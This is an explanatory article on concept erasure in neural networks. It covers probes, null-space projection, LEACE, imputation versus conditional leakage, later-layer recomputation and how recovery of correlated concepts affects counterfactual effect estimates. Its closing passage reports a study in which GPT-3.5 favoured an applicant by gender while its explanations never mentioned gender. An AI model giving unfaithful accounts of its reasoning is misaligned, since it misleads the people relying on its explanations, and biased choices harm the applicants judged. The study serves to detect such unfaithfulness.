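# Why a concept removed from a model's representation can be recovered from correlated concepts, and the objectives meant to prevent it

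## What do "removing" and "recovering" a concept mean?

Concept removal, or concept erasure, is a family of techniques for deleting one property of an input, such as a text's topic or its author's gender, from the numbers that a neural network computes about that input. Researchers often use it to test whether the property influences the network's predictions, by deleting the property, running the rest of the network again and comparing the two outputs. But most concepts are correlated with others, so a deleted concept may still be easy to guess from the ones that remain.

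*Seeing Through VisualBERT* (Bandyopadhyay, Hasanuzzaman and Ekbal, 2024) describes a classifier for offensive memes that uses 18 labelled concepts, including "holocaust" (535 memes) and "nazism" (510). The classifier receives each meme together with a weighted sum of vectors, one per concept. Setting a concept's weight to zero removes it from the sum, and the paper uses the resulting change in predicted probability to estimate how much the concept caused the prediction. But removing "holocaust" this way leaves the vector for "nazism" in the sum. Because the two labels tend to occur together in the data, the sum still carries information about "holocaust".

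Bandyopadhyay and colleagues call the deleted concept the treated concept and the correlated ones control concepts. They took the terms from *CausaLM* (2021) by Feder, Oved and colleagues, who borrowed from causal inference, where a "treatment" is the cause whose effect an investigator wants to measure. A control concept can reveal the treated concept, as "nazism" does here. Removing the treated concept can also damage control concepts. Avitan (2026), in *MANCE*, attributes the difficulty of concept erasure to this risk, because representations encode many concepts that correlate with the target. Z will stand for the treated concept and W for a control concept.

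### Concepts, representations and probes

Feder and colleagues use "concept" to mean something more abstract than a word, such as a text's sentiment, formality or topics. One of their examples is a political commentary about Donald Trump from CNN's website. They argue that a classifier could probably still identify whom the article discusses if his name were removed. The concept is therefore spread over much more of the text than his name.

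Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another. The list at a chosen layer is the representation of the input, written E before removal and E′ after it. In the meme classifier, each concept vector holds 768 numbers, and no single number has to correspond to anything a person could name. Just as a list of two numbers is a point on a sheet of paper, a list of 768 numbers is a point in a space with 768 axes. A direction in that space need not run along any of the axes, and a network may well encode gender along a direction to which hundreds of the numbers contribute a little.

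To find out what a representation encodes, researchers train a probe, a separate classifier that predicts a label from the representation. They run labelled inputs through a trained model, collect the representations at one layer, and train the probe on them (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). A linear probe multiplies each number in the representation by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. The weights define a direction, and the total measures how far along that direction the representation lies. A nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network, can detect patterns that no single weighted sum captures, such as whether two numbers have the same sign.

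Once a probe has found a direction, a projection can delete it. If u is that direction, scaled to length one, the projected representation is

E′ = E − (E·u)u,

where E·u is the weighted sum that the probe computes. Every point slides along u until its position on that line is zero. A lamp directly overhead does something similar when it flattens an object to its shadow on the floor: the height disappears and the outline stays.

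Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together. It is the average, over all inputs, of the product of the two quantities' deviations from their own averages. Zero covariance rules out a linear trend between them, but not other kinds of dependence. For example, if x takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, then x and x² have zero covariance, even though x determines x². *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that no linear predictor of Z from the representation beats a constant guess if and only if Z has zero covariance with every number in the representation. The paper calls this linear guardedness.

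### A two-concept example

Two binary concepts are enough to show the problem. Z and W are each present in half of the inputs, and they match in 80% of them:

| | W present | W absent |
|---|---|---|
| Z present | 40% | 10% |
| Z absent | 10% | 40% |

The proportions were chosen for convenience, but Elazar and Goldberg (2018) built training sets with the same skew in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. In one design, men wrote 80% of the tweets with positive sentiment and 20% of those with negative sentiment.

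Let the representation consist of two numbers, E = (z, w). The number z is +1/2 when Z is present and −1/2 when it is absent, and w does the same for W. Both average to zero. Their product is +1/4 in the 80% of inputs where the concepts match and −1/4 in the other 20%, so their covariance is 0.8 × 1/4 − 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.15. Each number has a variance of 0.25, which makes the correlation 0.15/0.25 = 0.6. (All figures for this example are arithmetic from the set-up; no experiment produced them.)

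The obvious way to remove Z is to project out the first axis, which leaves E′ = (0, w). Whether Z can still be recovered from E′ depends on the method used to look for it.

### Four readers

A reader here is anyone or anything that tries to predict Z from E′. A reader recovers Z if it predicts Z more accurately than it would by always guessing Z's most common value. That baseline is 50% in the two-concept example, but it can be much higher. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) probed a language model for named-entity labels, which mark words as part of the name of a person, place or organisation. A single label covered 86% of the words in the data, so the probe's accuracy of 93.5% was only about 7.5 percentage points above the baseline.

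The old decoder, the classifier that the removal targeted, is the easiest reader to defeat. In the example, it uses the first number, which is now always 0, so it is right half of the time. The projection guarantees this result, so the result is not evidence that Z is gone. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) illustrates this with a representation that holds the same fact twice, (y, y). Deleting the first copy disables a probe that relied on it, but a new probe trained on (0, y) reads the second copy without loss. Trained networks behaved the same way. In a small Transformer that tracks how deeply brackets nest, the original probe scored 1.000, and a probe refitted after the projection also scored 1.000.

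Elazar and Goldberg had found the same gap with adversarial training, in which an encoder learns to make a concept classifier fail. The classifier used in training predicted the race of a tweet's author (inferred from dialect) with 49.0% accuracy, no better than chance. They then trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same data, and it reached 56.0%.

A newly trained linear probe is thus a stricter test of removal than the old decoder. In the two-concept example, it learns to predict "Z present" whenever w is positive, and it is right for 80% of inputs. Jiang's result looks similar but has a different cause, because in that example a second copy of the target survived the deletion. In the two-concept example, only Z's association with W survived, and W was supposed to stay. With real data, nobody knows in advance how good a surviving copy might be, and a retrained probe's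 accuracy alone can't distinguish the two situations.

Nonlinear probes can succeed where linear ones fail. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) took vectors for words with strong male or female associations, trained a linear classifier to separate them, projected out the direction it used, and repeated this for 35 rounds. Linear accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a neural network with one hidden layer still recovered the gender association with 85.0% accuracy. Belinkov reports evidence that nonlinear probes are more prone than linear ones to memorising their training labels, but a gap this large is hard to explain by memorisation alone. In the two-concept example, a nonlinear probe does no better than a linear one, because E′ contains a single number with two possible values and the linear probe already makes the best use of it.

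The remaining reader knows W for each input and also has E′. Someone who knows W can guess Z correctly 80% of the time without seeing a representation, and E′ = (0, w) adds nothing to that. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, call the guess from W alone "imputation" and whatever E′ reveals beyond it "conditional leakage", so the 80% in the example is all imputation. Elazar and Goldberg instead dealt with imputation by training and testing their attacker on balanced data, in which sentiment carries no information about the author's gender, so that only traces of gender itself could help.

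Knowing W can also make it possible to recover a concept that could not be recovered without it. *Null It Out* points out that linear classifiers may be unable to predict gender across a dataset of people from several professions, yet able to predict it among the nurses alone. This can happen because a pattern within one profession may cancel out over the full population.

Whether a concept counts as "removed" therefore depends on who or what is trying to recover it. The formal definitions make this dependence explicit. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) defines a representation as guarded only with respect to a specific family of classifiers, so the same representation can be guarded against one family but not another. With E′ = (0, w), the old decoder cannot recover Z, a new probe can predict Z correctly for 80% of inputs, and a person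 who already knows W learns nothing new.

### Three purposes, three standards

Which reader ought to count depends on why anyone wanted the concept gone.

Privacy requires the strictest standard. He and colleagues consider hospitals that share representations of chest X-rays instead of the images, so that others can train detectors for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. From the same representations, an attacker may also be able to infer whether a patient had a chest tube, and therefore a history of invasive treatment. The hospital has to protect against attackers who can train any kind of model, including nonlinear ones, and who may also know the diagnosis, W. Because the diagnosis is itself informative about the tube, no edit to the representation can hide that information from someone who has the diagnosis. He and colleagues therefore ask how much the release discloses beyond what W already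 does.

In fairness applications, the aim is to make decisions that do not depend on a protected attribute. Elazar and Goldberg mention credit ratings, insurance rates and hiring, and note that leaving the attribute out of the input is not enough because other features correlate with it. Developers who remove gender from a representation will often train a new classifier on what is left, so the main concern is whether a retrained probe can recover gender. They also want to keep the information their task needs. Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, give the example of a CV-screening system in which erasing gender may make profession harder to predict, because some professions are strongly associated with gender. Even if a retrained probe cannot recover gender, the system may be unfair in other ways. Ravfogel, Elazar and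 colleagues warn that a classifier oblivious to gender may not satisfy other criteria, such as equality of odds, which compares error rates between groups.

Explanation, the purpose of the meme study, instead requires knowing whether the model uses a concept. A probe cannot show this. As Belinkov stresses, it shows only that the representation correlates with the concept, and the model may not use the information the probe finds. Elazar and colleagues tested this on BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. A linear probe predicted whether a word begins a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, against a baseline of 59.3%. Removing that information barely changed BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.0% before and 94.2% after. Removing fine-grained parts of speech cut accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Part of that loss comes from deleting so many directions at once, since deleting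 the same number of random directions lowered accuracy to 56.5%, but the remaining loss is large.

We can attribute such a drop to Z only if E′ approximates a counterfactual representation, which is what the network would have computed had Z been absent and everything else the same. Damage to W counts as an error here even if every probe for Z fails, because the change in output then reflects both the removal of Z and the damage to W. The network also has to stay frozen, which can make the choice of projection matter. Holsteg and colleagues prove that two projections that delete the same directions but map the data onto different subspaces lead to identical predictions if an unregularised linear classifier is retrained on the result. In a frozen model, the same two projections will typically produce different outputs, and so different estimates of the concept's effect.

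An explanation of the network depends on what the rest of the network can recover from the edited representation, using the weights it learned while Z was still present. Probes are stand-ins for the rest of the network. A new probe that recovers "holocaust" from the "nazism" vector was trained on the edited representation to do so, but the later layers of the meme classifier were not.

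## Why can a removed concept be predicted from the concepts left behind?

A concept can stay predictable after its removal for four reasons. A correlated control concept that was left in place may predict it, in which case there may be nothing to repair. The network may encode the concept along several directions, only some of which were removed. A linear removal may leave nonlinear traces of the concept. Later layers may also recompute the concept from parts of the input that the removal did not affect.

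### Correlated concepts

In the two-concept example, a predictor given E′ = (0, w) is still right about Z for 80% of inputs, and deleting z more carefully could not lower that figure.

Several control concepts together can predict Z better than any one of them. Suppose the representation holds three, each of which matches Z in 80% of inputs. Suppose also that they are independent given Z, meaning that among inputs with the same value of Z, knowing one control does not help predict the others. A majority vote of the three is right when all of them match Z (probability 0.8³ = 0.512) or when exactly two do (probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), so it is right 89.6% of the time. Five such controls would give 94.2%. A linear probe can compute the vote by adding the numbers for the controls and checking the sign of the total.

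Three controls that always appeared together would predict no better than one, so the vote would stay at 80%. Real concepts probably lie between these extremes. When Bandyopadhyay and colleagues set the weight of "holocaust" to zero, 17 other concepts remained, including "nazism", "genocide" and "white supremacy". A meme with one of these labels may well have another.

### Imputation and conditional leakage

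He and colleagues distinguish imputation from conditional leakage. Imputation requires only that Z and W be statistically dependent. Conditional leakage requires E′ and Z to be dependent given W, so that E′ still helps to predict Z among inputs with the same value of W.

The two-concept example has imputation but no conditional leakage, because E′ is constant among inputs with the same value of W. He and colleagues also give an example of conditional leakage without imputation. Let Z and W be independent, each present in half of the inputs, and let E′ record only whether they match. Neither W nor E′ alone helps to predict Z, but together they determine Z for every input.

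Only conditional leakage is a failure of the removal itself, because no edit to a representation can change how often two concepts occur together in the data. But diagnosing it depends on listing the right controls. An analyst who knew of only one of the three controls above would find that E′ raised accuracy from 80% to 89.6%, and would mistake the difference for conditional leakage even though the deletion of z was exact.

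Checking whether a probe does better than W alone would is a shortcut that can miss conditional leakage, as He et al. show. They measure prediction by AUROC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher score to a random input with Z than to a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The best AUROC obtainable from W alone is 1/2 + |β|/2, where β is how much more common W is among inputs with Z than among inputs without it. In the two-concept example, β is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the maximum is 0.8. In the hospital's chest X-rays, about 88% of images with a chest tube show a collapsed lung, against 11% of those without, so the maximum is 0.886.

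He and colleagues edited the X-ray representations with LEACE, the method that Belrose and colleagues built on their zero-covariance theorem. LEACE changes a representation as little as possible while bringing its covariance with Z to zero. Attackers who saw only the edited representations reached an AUROC of 0.804, which is below the ceiling. The representations still disclosed information beyond the diagnosis. Among images with the same diagnosis, where a reader with no extra information would score 0.5, attackers who also knew the diagnosis reached 0.771. An AUROC below the ceiling therefore does not rule out conditional leakage, although one above it proves that leakage exists. He and colleagues also prove that, when Z and W are associated, no removal that keeps W linearly readable can block linear prediction of Z both overall and within each value of W.

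### Co-occurrence and overlap

"Holocaust" and "nazism" may be linked because their labels occur in the same memes, because their vectors point in similar directions, or both. Avitan names both kinds of link, correlation in the data and superposition, as reasons why concepts become entangled. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) explains superposition as the hypothesis that networks fit in more features than they have neurons by encoding them along directions that are not at right angles to each other.

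In the two-concept example, z and w co-occur without overlapping, since they have a correlation of 0.6 but lie on perpendicular axes. Concepts can also overlap without being correlated. Suppose Z and W are independent and the representation is a sum, like the meme classifier's. When present, Z adds the vector (1, 0) to the sum and W adds (0.6, 0.8). Removing Z means leaving out (1, 0), but a reader that uses the first number to detect Z still gets 0.6 from W whenever W is present. This is a false alarm that doesn't help predict Z, because inputs with W are no more likely than others to have Z. Projecting out the first axis would stop the false alarms, but it would also shorten W's vector to (0, 0.8).

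If the two concepts overlap and also match in 80% of inputs, the reader predicts Z correctly 80% of the time without any retraining. This matters for a frozen network, whose later layers cannot learn a new way to read E′. A decoder trained before the removal might have learned to correct for the overlap, here by subtracting 0.75 times the second number from the first. That correction cannot work for every concept once there are more concepts than dimensions, because their vectors can't all be linearly independent. Different mixtures of concepts then produce the same representation, as *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) proves.

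### Redundant directions

A network may also encode the treated concept itself along more than one direction. One sign of this might be how many rounds iterative null-space projection, the procedure of Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, needs before new probes fail. Elazar and colleagues applied it to BERT, whose representations hold 768 numbers. Removing information about where phrases start took 18 rounds and 36 directions. Removing coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, took 22 rounds and 264 directions, and removing labels for grammatical relations took 738 directions, nearly the whole space.

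It is tempting to read such totals as the number of places where the network stores the concept. The reading is mistaken, as Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*. They take two independent, normally distributed numbers, S and N, and a concept that is present when S is positive. If the representation is (S, N), one round removes the concept. If it is (S + N, N), which contains exactly the same information, the procedure needs two:

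- The best linear probe recovers S by subtracting the second number from the first, so its direction is (1, −1).
- Deleting that direction leaves only what lies along (1, 1), which is proportional to S + 2N.
- The sign of S + 2N agrees with the sign of S in about 65% of inputs (a figure computed here from the construction), so a new probe still beats guessing.

The surviving signal was S mixed with noise, not a second copy of S. Setting the first number to zero would have removed S completely in one step. Jin and colleagues also tested representations of eight numbers in which removing two directions is enough to remove the target. The procedure stopped after two rounds when the coordinates were perpendicular, but took eight rounds in all 200 skewed coordinate systems they tried. So BERT's 18 rounds for phrase starts show that some signal survived the early projections, but they don't show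 that BERT stored it 18 times.

Jiang's bracket-tracking Transformer is better evidence of redundancy, because an imperfectly correlated concept could not explain the refitted probe's perfect score. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports a less extreme result across a range of concepts in Transformers. On average, deleting a single concept direction removed 66.3% of the separation between inputs with and without the concept, while deleting a random direction removed 0.07%. The paper concludes that concept information is distributed across the network. The remaining third may include correlated concepts as well as further copies of the deleted concept, and the average does not distinguish them.

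### Nonlinear traces

Even a removal that defeats every retrained linear probe can leave the concept fully recoverable. In the two-concept example, deleting z leaves a covariance of 0.15 between w and Z, which is why a linear probe still works. Apart from rescaling, only one weighted sum of the two numbers has zero covariance with Z, namely w − 0.6z. A removal that deletes just one direction and achieves linear guardedness therefore has to keep that sum and nothing else. It takes four values:

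| | W present | W absent |
|---|---|---|
| Z present | 0.2 (40% of inputs) | −0.8 (10%) |
| Z absent | 0.8 (10%) | −0.2 (40%) |

The average is zero whether Z is present or absent, so a linear probe trained in the usual way learns to ignore the number and guesses. But each value belongs to only one combination of Z and W. A nonlinear reader can learn that 0.2 and −0.8 mean "Z present" and be right for every input, compared with 80% after the simple deletion of z. A reader who knows W needs only to tell 0.2 from 0.8, or −0.8 from −0.2. The stricter linear removal has thus replaced imputation with conditional leakage. (This too is arithmetic from the example. Real representations are noisy, which would blur the four values together.)

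He and colleagues found a similar gap in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes such as smiling. They applied LEACE to the outputs of four image encoders and averaged the results over 85 pairs of attributes. On the data used to fit the removal, a linear probe scored an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as the method guarantees. On new images, linear attackers scored 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the encoder, and small neural networks scored 0.863 to 0.903. The control attribute in each pair cannot account for this, since most of the pairs were only weakly associated. Other facial attributes may have contributed, because the attackers had access to everything LEACE left in the representation.

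How much a nonlinear probe detects also depends on when it was trained. Avitan observes that after an edit removes the easiest signal, a new probe can detect what remains. His method for nonlinear removal therefore trains a new probe from scratch every eight rounds.

### Recomputation in later layers

In a Transformer, each layer reads a vector for every word, draws on the vectors of other words through a mechanism called attention, and adds its output to the word's vector. Removing a concept at one layer changes the vectors there, but later layers still compute from whatever information remains in them.

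Elazar and colleagues tested whether later layers restore a removed concept. They removed a property from one layer of BERT, let the remaining layers run, and trained probes on each of them. For coarse parts of speech, removal at any of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of later probes by only 5.7 to 12.7 percentage points, while removal in the second half of the network lowered it by 16.6 to 46.4 points. The pattern reversed when BERT had to infer a hidden word from its context. After removal at the second layer, later probes reached only 32.7% to 42.1% accuracy, against a baseline of about 32%. Elazar and colleagues leave the explanation open, but one possibility is that a visible word usually determines its part of speech, so later layers could recover the property from the word's identity.

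Their experiment shows that the property became linearly readable again, but not what the later layers derived it from. The projection skipped the special tokens that BERT adds to mark the boundaries of a text, so later layers could still get the property from those tokens through attention. They may also have turned nonlinear traces of the property back into linear ones. In the two-concept example, a layer with a few hidden units can compute z from the four values of w − 0.6z. The probes may have relied on correlated features, as Elazar and colleagues warn.

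Other studies ablate, or switch off, a component of a network and measure how far the output recovers. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) tests networks that make predictions from tables of data. Skipping a layer sometimes caused a large immediate drop in performance that later layers reversed, although performance typically did not recover after changes to the early layers of one model, TabPFN (2.5). *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examines language models and attributes the recovery to dormant backups, components that appear irrelevant until the primary ones are gone. It finds these backups by ablating the primary components first, then ranking the others by how much the effect of ablating them has increased.

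Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that compensating components switch on at all. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried slightly more than half of the verdict. They then weakened the signal from these neurons step by step, and finally reversed it, while measuring the contribution of components downstream. A backup that switched on would show no change until the signal fell below some level. Instead, most contributions changed in proportion to the signal. Of the 81 downstream directions tested, 52 were what the paper calls counterweights, which oppose the core neurons' signal in the intact model and oppose it less as it weakens. (Ahmad and colleagues had selected directions linked to words for truth and falsity, so the share may not hold for other components.)

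Counterweights can look like recovery. Suppose a neuron adds 10 units to an output and a counterweight cancels 40% of whatever the neuron adds, leaving a net contribution of 6. Ablating the neuron lowers the output by 6 units, not 10, but no layer has recomputed the missing signal.

This kind of opposition seems to be common in language models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that adjacent layers partly reverse each other's output in five of seven model families, and that a layer adjusts the strength of its correction based on the previous layer's output. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern. In models that do, deleting part of one layer's output probably also reduces the next layer's correction. The final output may therefore change less than the size of the deletion suggests, even if the concept never returns.

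## When does recovery undermine a counterfactual claim?

Whether recovery undermines a counterfactual claim depends on what survived the removal and which classifier produces the output afterwards. If part of the removed concept Z survived, the estimate of Z's effect is likely to be too small. The estimate can also be too small if researchers train a new classifier after the removal, because it may learn to use the correlated concept W in place of Z. But if Z can be recovered only through W and the original classifier stays frozen, recovery doesn't indicate an error, because a correct counterfactual representation should allow it.

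### Three estimates of a concept's effect

The basic quantity in causal inference is the average treatment effect. It compares the average outcome if everyone received a treatment with the average outcome if nobody did:

ATE = mean[Y | do(T = 1)] − mean[Y | do(T = 0)]

Y is the outcome and T the treatment. The "do" means that someone sets T from outside instead of merely observing it, which makes a difference as soon as concepts correlate. Take a classifier that outputs 1 when W is present and 0 when it is absent, and that ignores Z. In the two-concept example, its average output is 0.8 among inputs with Z and 0.2 among inputs without it, so a passive comparison credits Z with an effect of 0.6. Setting Z in each input while leaving W alone would change nothing. (The figures for this example are again arithmetic from the set-up.)

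Goyal, Shalit and Kim adapted the idea to image classifiers in 2019, under the name "causal concept effect". As Feder and colleagues restate it:

CaCE = ‖ mean[p | do(Z = 1)] − mean[p | do(Z = 0)] ‖

p is the classifier's list of class probabilities, and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute values. If the average probabilities of three classes move from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), the effect is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6.

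Computing this requires inputs in which Z changes and everything else stays the same. Feder and colleagues could write such inputs for some concepts. To change gender, for instance, they turned "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym" into the same sentence about Dan. But changing the topic of a product review would mean rewriting the whole review. They therefore leave the text alone and replace its representation with one from a second encoder, which they train to forget Z and keep W. They call the resulting estimate the textual representation-based average treatment effect:

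TReATE = mean over inputs of ‖ p(E) − p(E′) ‖

This formula takes absolute values before averaging, whereas CaCE averages first. (Feder and colleagues also define TReATE with the averaging first, but they compute both it and the true effects they compare it with input by input.) The order matters when a concept shifts predictions in different directions for different inputs. Suppose that removing Z raises the probability of one of two classes by 0.2 for half of the inputs and lowers it by 0.2 for the rest. Averaging first gives an effect of zero, while the input-by-input version gives 0.4. Taking absolute values first prevents opposite effects from cancelling, but it also prevents random differences between the two sets of outputs from cancelling.

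With two classes, the sum of absolute differences is twice the change in either probability. The worked examples below use the change in one probability.

### Direct and total effects

None of these formulas specifies whether W should change when someone sets Z. Holding W fixed gives the direct effect of Z on the classifier. If Z causes W, setting Z would also change W in some inputs, and the total effect includes the classifier's response to that change.

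For the classifier that looks only at W, the direct effect of Z is zero. If Z causes W and raises its probability from 20% to 80%, setting Z raises the classifier's average output from 0.2 to 0.8, a total effect of 0.6. If W causes Z instead, or something else causes both, the total effect is also zero. Z and W would match in 80% of inputs in all three cases, so an analyst cannot determine from the data alone whether the total effect is 0.6 or zero.

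Feder and colleagues give the example of a classifier that reads a clinical note and predicts whether the hospital will keep or release the patient. The patient's depression, anxiety and suicidality influence the doctor's recommendation, which shapes the note. Feder and colleagues argue that nobody could remove all information about depression from the note's representation and still preserve everything about the recommendation, because the recommendation partly results from the depression. Their method would then measure depression's direct and indirect effects together. If depression were the recommendation's only cause, nobody could know what the doctor would have recommended without it, and they conclude that the method could not estimate the effect of either depression or the recommendation.

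For the memes, the direct effect seems to be the relevant one. A meme's subject probably leads to both "holocaust" and "nazism", so it is hard to argue that either concept causes the other. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues also say that a counterfactual representation should be insensitive to the removed concept and similar to the original for all other concepts, which amounts to holding those concepts fixed.

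### The argument that recovery voids the claim

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues also require that nobody be able to recover the treated concept from its counterfactual representation: "Otherwise, it is not even a counterfactual." This reasoning has some appeal because a counterfactual for "holocaust" is supposed to represent the meme as if the concept had been absent. If someone can still tell that the concept was there, the removal seems to have failed, and the change in the output cannot be the effect of the concept's absence.

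A reader may be able to predict a concept that is no longer present. Suppose an editor could rewrite every input in the two-concept example so that Z is absent and nothing else changes. The network would then compute E = (−1/2, w) for every input, but a reader could still use w to predict whether each input originally had Z, with 80% accuracy. Similarly, if a retoucher painted a chest tube out of an X-ray without touching the lung, a radiologist who saw that the lung had collapsed would still have reason to suspect a tube.

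Reducing that 80% to 50% would require changing W. W is present in 80% of the inputs with Z and 20% of those without it, and it can be used to predict Z unless the two rates are equal. Making them equal means giving at least 30% of all inputs the wrong value of W. The classifier that uses only W would change its output for those inputs, so Z would appear to affect a classifier that ignores it. If researchers want the direct effect of Z, requiring that Z be unrecoverable therefore causes the error that the requirement was meant to prevent.

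The total effect is different because, if Z causes W, many of the inputs would have lacked W if they had lacked Z. Setting Z to "absent" everywhere would leave W present in 20% of inputs, whether or not they originally had Z, so W could no longer be used to infer Z's original value. This also requires changing W in 30% of inputs, but here the change is correct. The requirement of Bandyopadhyay and colleagues therefore makes sense if researchers want the total effect and every correlated concept is correlated with Z because Z causes it, which would be unusual.

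Feder and colleagues use another criterion, that two inputs identical except for Z should receive the same representation after the removal. They add that the representation should encode the other concepts much as before, because otherwise an encoder that maps every input to the same point would meet the criterion.

This criterion and a linear probe can lead to opposite conclusions. The simple deletion, E′ = (0, w), meets the criterion because the representation depends only on W, yet a retrained linear probe recovers Z for 80% of inputs. No linear probe can recover Z from the linearly guarded representation w − 0.6z, but this representation violates the criterion because it still varies with z. An analyst who relied on the probe would therefore reject the correct counterfactual and accept the incorrect one. Conditional leakage is a better guide if the analyst has listed the right controls,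 since only w − 0.6z has it.

By Feder and colleagues' criterion, setting the weight of "holocaust" to zero is enough to make the meme classifier's weighted sum a counterfactual, because two memes whose weights differed only for that concept would then have the same sum, and "nazism" would contribute what it did before. A more serious problem is that the classifier also receives the meme's text and image, which the removal leaves unchanged. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that their training discourages the model from classifying a meme by its text and image alone, and that their treatment of the concept vectors clarifies what each concept contributes. But a text that no longer predicts offensiveness on its own may still reveal that it is about the Holocaust. Zeroing the weight measures the effect of the concept vector, which may differ from the effect of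 the concept's presence in the meme.

"Counterfactual" also has a stricter meaning, which *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) takes from Judea Pearl's work on causality. In Pearl's terms, editing a representation is an intervention, and it shows how the altered model behaves in general. A counterfactual concerns one particular outcome, such as how a given sentence would have read if the altered model had produced it. Language models choose each word partly at random, so the comparison is fair only if both versions use the same random draws. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore describe the choice of a word as adding a random number to each candidate's score and picking the highest total. They infer random numbers that could have produced the observed sentence, then reuse them with the altered model.

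The distinction matters less for the estimates above, since a classifier that only outputs probabilities makes no random draws. The experiments are still relevant to those estimates because common interventions on models such as GPT2-XL had unintended side effects even with the randomness held fixed. Interventions on gender changed completions unrelated to gender, and a probe for gender would not detect such changes.

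### Retrained and frozen classifiers

Recovery through W does cause errors when researchers retrain the classifier. Suppose the original classifier outputs a probability of 1 when Z is present and 0 when it is absent. After a perfect removal, researchers train a new classifier on (0, w) with the original labels. It has no access to Z but learns to use W as a substitute, and its predictions match the original ones for 80% of inputs. Removing Z therefore appears to change only 20% of predictions, even though the original classifier based every prediction on Z.

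A frozen classifier can't make this substitution. If it computes 1/2 + z, it gives no weight to w, and with z deleted it outputs 0.5 for every input. The table compares the possible procedures for this classifier and for one that computes 1/2 + w. The first row is the difference between two average outputs, and the others are average changes in the output:

| Procedure | Classifier that outputs Z | Classifier that outputs W |
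|---|---|---|
| Compare inputs with and without Z | 1 | 0.6 |
| Switch Z in every input, keep W | 1 | 0 |
| Delete z, keep the classifier frozen | 0.5 | 0 |
| Delete z, retrain the classifier | 0.32 | 0 |
| Delete z, change W until nothing reveals Z, keep the classifier frozen | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The estimate of 0.32 holds if the retrained classifier outputs calibrated probabilities, 0.8 when W is present and 0.2 when it is not. Its output then differs from the original's by 0.2 for the 80% of inputs in which the concepts match and by 0.8 for the other 20%. More generally, if the concepts match in a share m of inputs, the retrained estimate is 2m(1 − m). With no correlation (m = 0.5), this equals the frozen estimate of 0.5. At m = 0.95 it falls below 0.1, although the original classifier's dependence on Z has not changed.

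Feder and colleagues use the same symbol for the classifier before and after the removal, but in their experiments they train a separate classifier on each representation, so this kind of substitution could affect their estimates. For gender and race, however, five of their six estimates were above the true effect, so substitution can't have been the main source of error. The estimates may be too high because two separately trained classifiers differ in ways unrelated to Z, and an average of absolute changes counts those differences as part of the effect. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues avoid both problems by running the same network and classifier on the sums with and without the concept.

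Freezing the classifier does not help if some of Z remains after removal. For example, if a representation holds Z twice, like the one Jiang used, and a classifier averages the two copies, deleting one copy changes the output by 0.25 instead of 0.5. The recovered information here is Z itself, which the frozen classifier was already using, so the estimate is half what it should be.

A frozen classifier may also have relied on W before the deletion. A classifier that computes 1/2 + 0.7z + 0.3w still responds to w afterward, so its output still correlates with Z. This correlation does not show that the removal failed, because it comes from the effect of W, which the direct effect of Z should exclude. The deletion changes the output by 0.35 for every input, half the 0.7 change that switching Z would produce.

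### Deleting a concept or replacing its value

Deletion has half the effect of switching in these examples because it sets z to 0, midway between the values for "present" and "absent", so the representation no longer indicates either. This is the counterfactual for an input that gives no information about Z, and such an input may never occur.

Feder and colleagues acknowledge the limitation that their method can remove a concept but can't change its value, for example by turning a sentence about a woman into one about a man. This hardly matters for adjectives, because deleting one usually leaves a normal sentence ("It's a lovely table" becomes "It's a table"). Gender is harder to delete from an English sentence that contains "he" or "she". The true effects they report for gender and race come from changing the concept's value, while TReATE measures the effect of omitting the concept from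 the representation. The two were close in their experiments, but they don't have to be, and in the examples above they differ by a factor of two.

The choice between deletion and replacement also arises when researchers edit the input itself. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, examine whether language models, when they explain an answer, mention the concepts that actually influenced it. They have a second language model rewrite each question, either replacing a concept's value or deleting it so that a reader cannot determine what it was. They then measure how much the answers change:

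effect = mean over alternative values of KL(answers after the edit ‖ answers before)

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. In one example from Matton and colleagues, GPT-3.5 had to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man (A) and a 26-year-old woman (B). It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the applicants' genders and kept their ages and skills, it still chose the woman, now applicant A, in 70%. The model's explanations never mentioned gender. The share for applicant A rose from 26% to 70%, which gives a divergence of 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.26) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.74), or about 0.42. This calculation uses the raw percentages, whereas Matton and colleagues estimate effects with a statistical model that pools information across questions.

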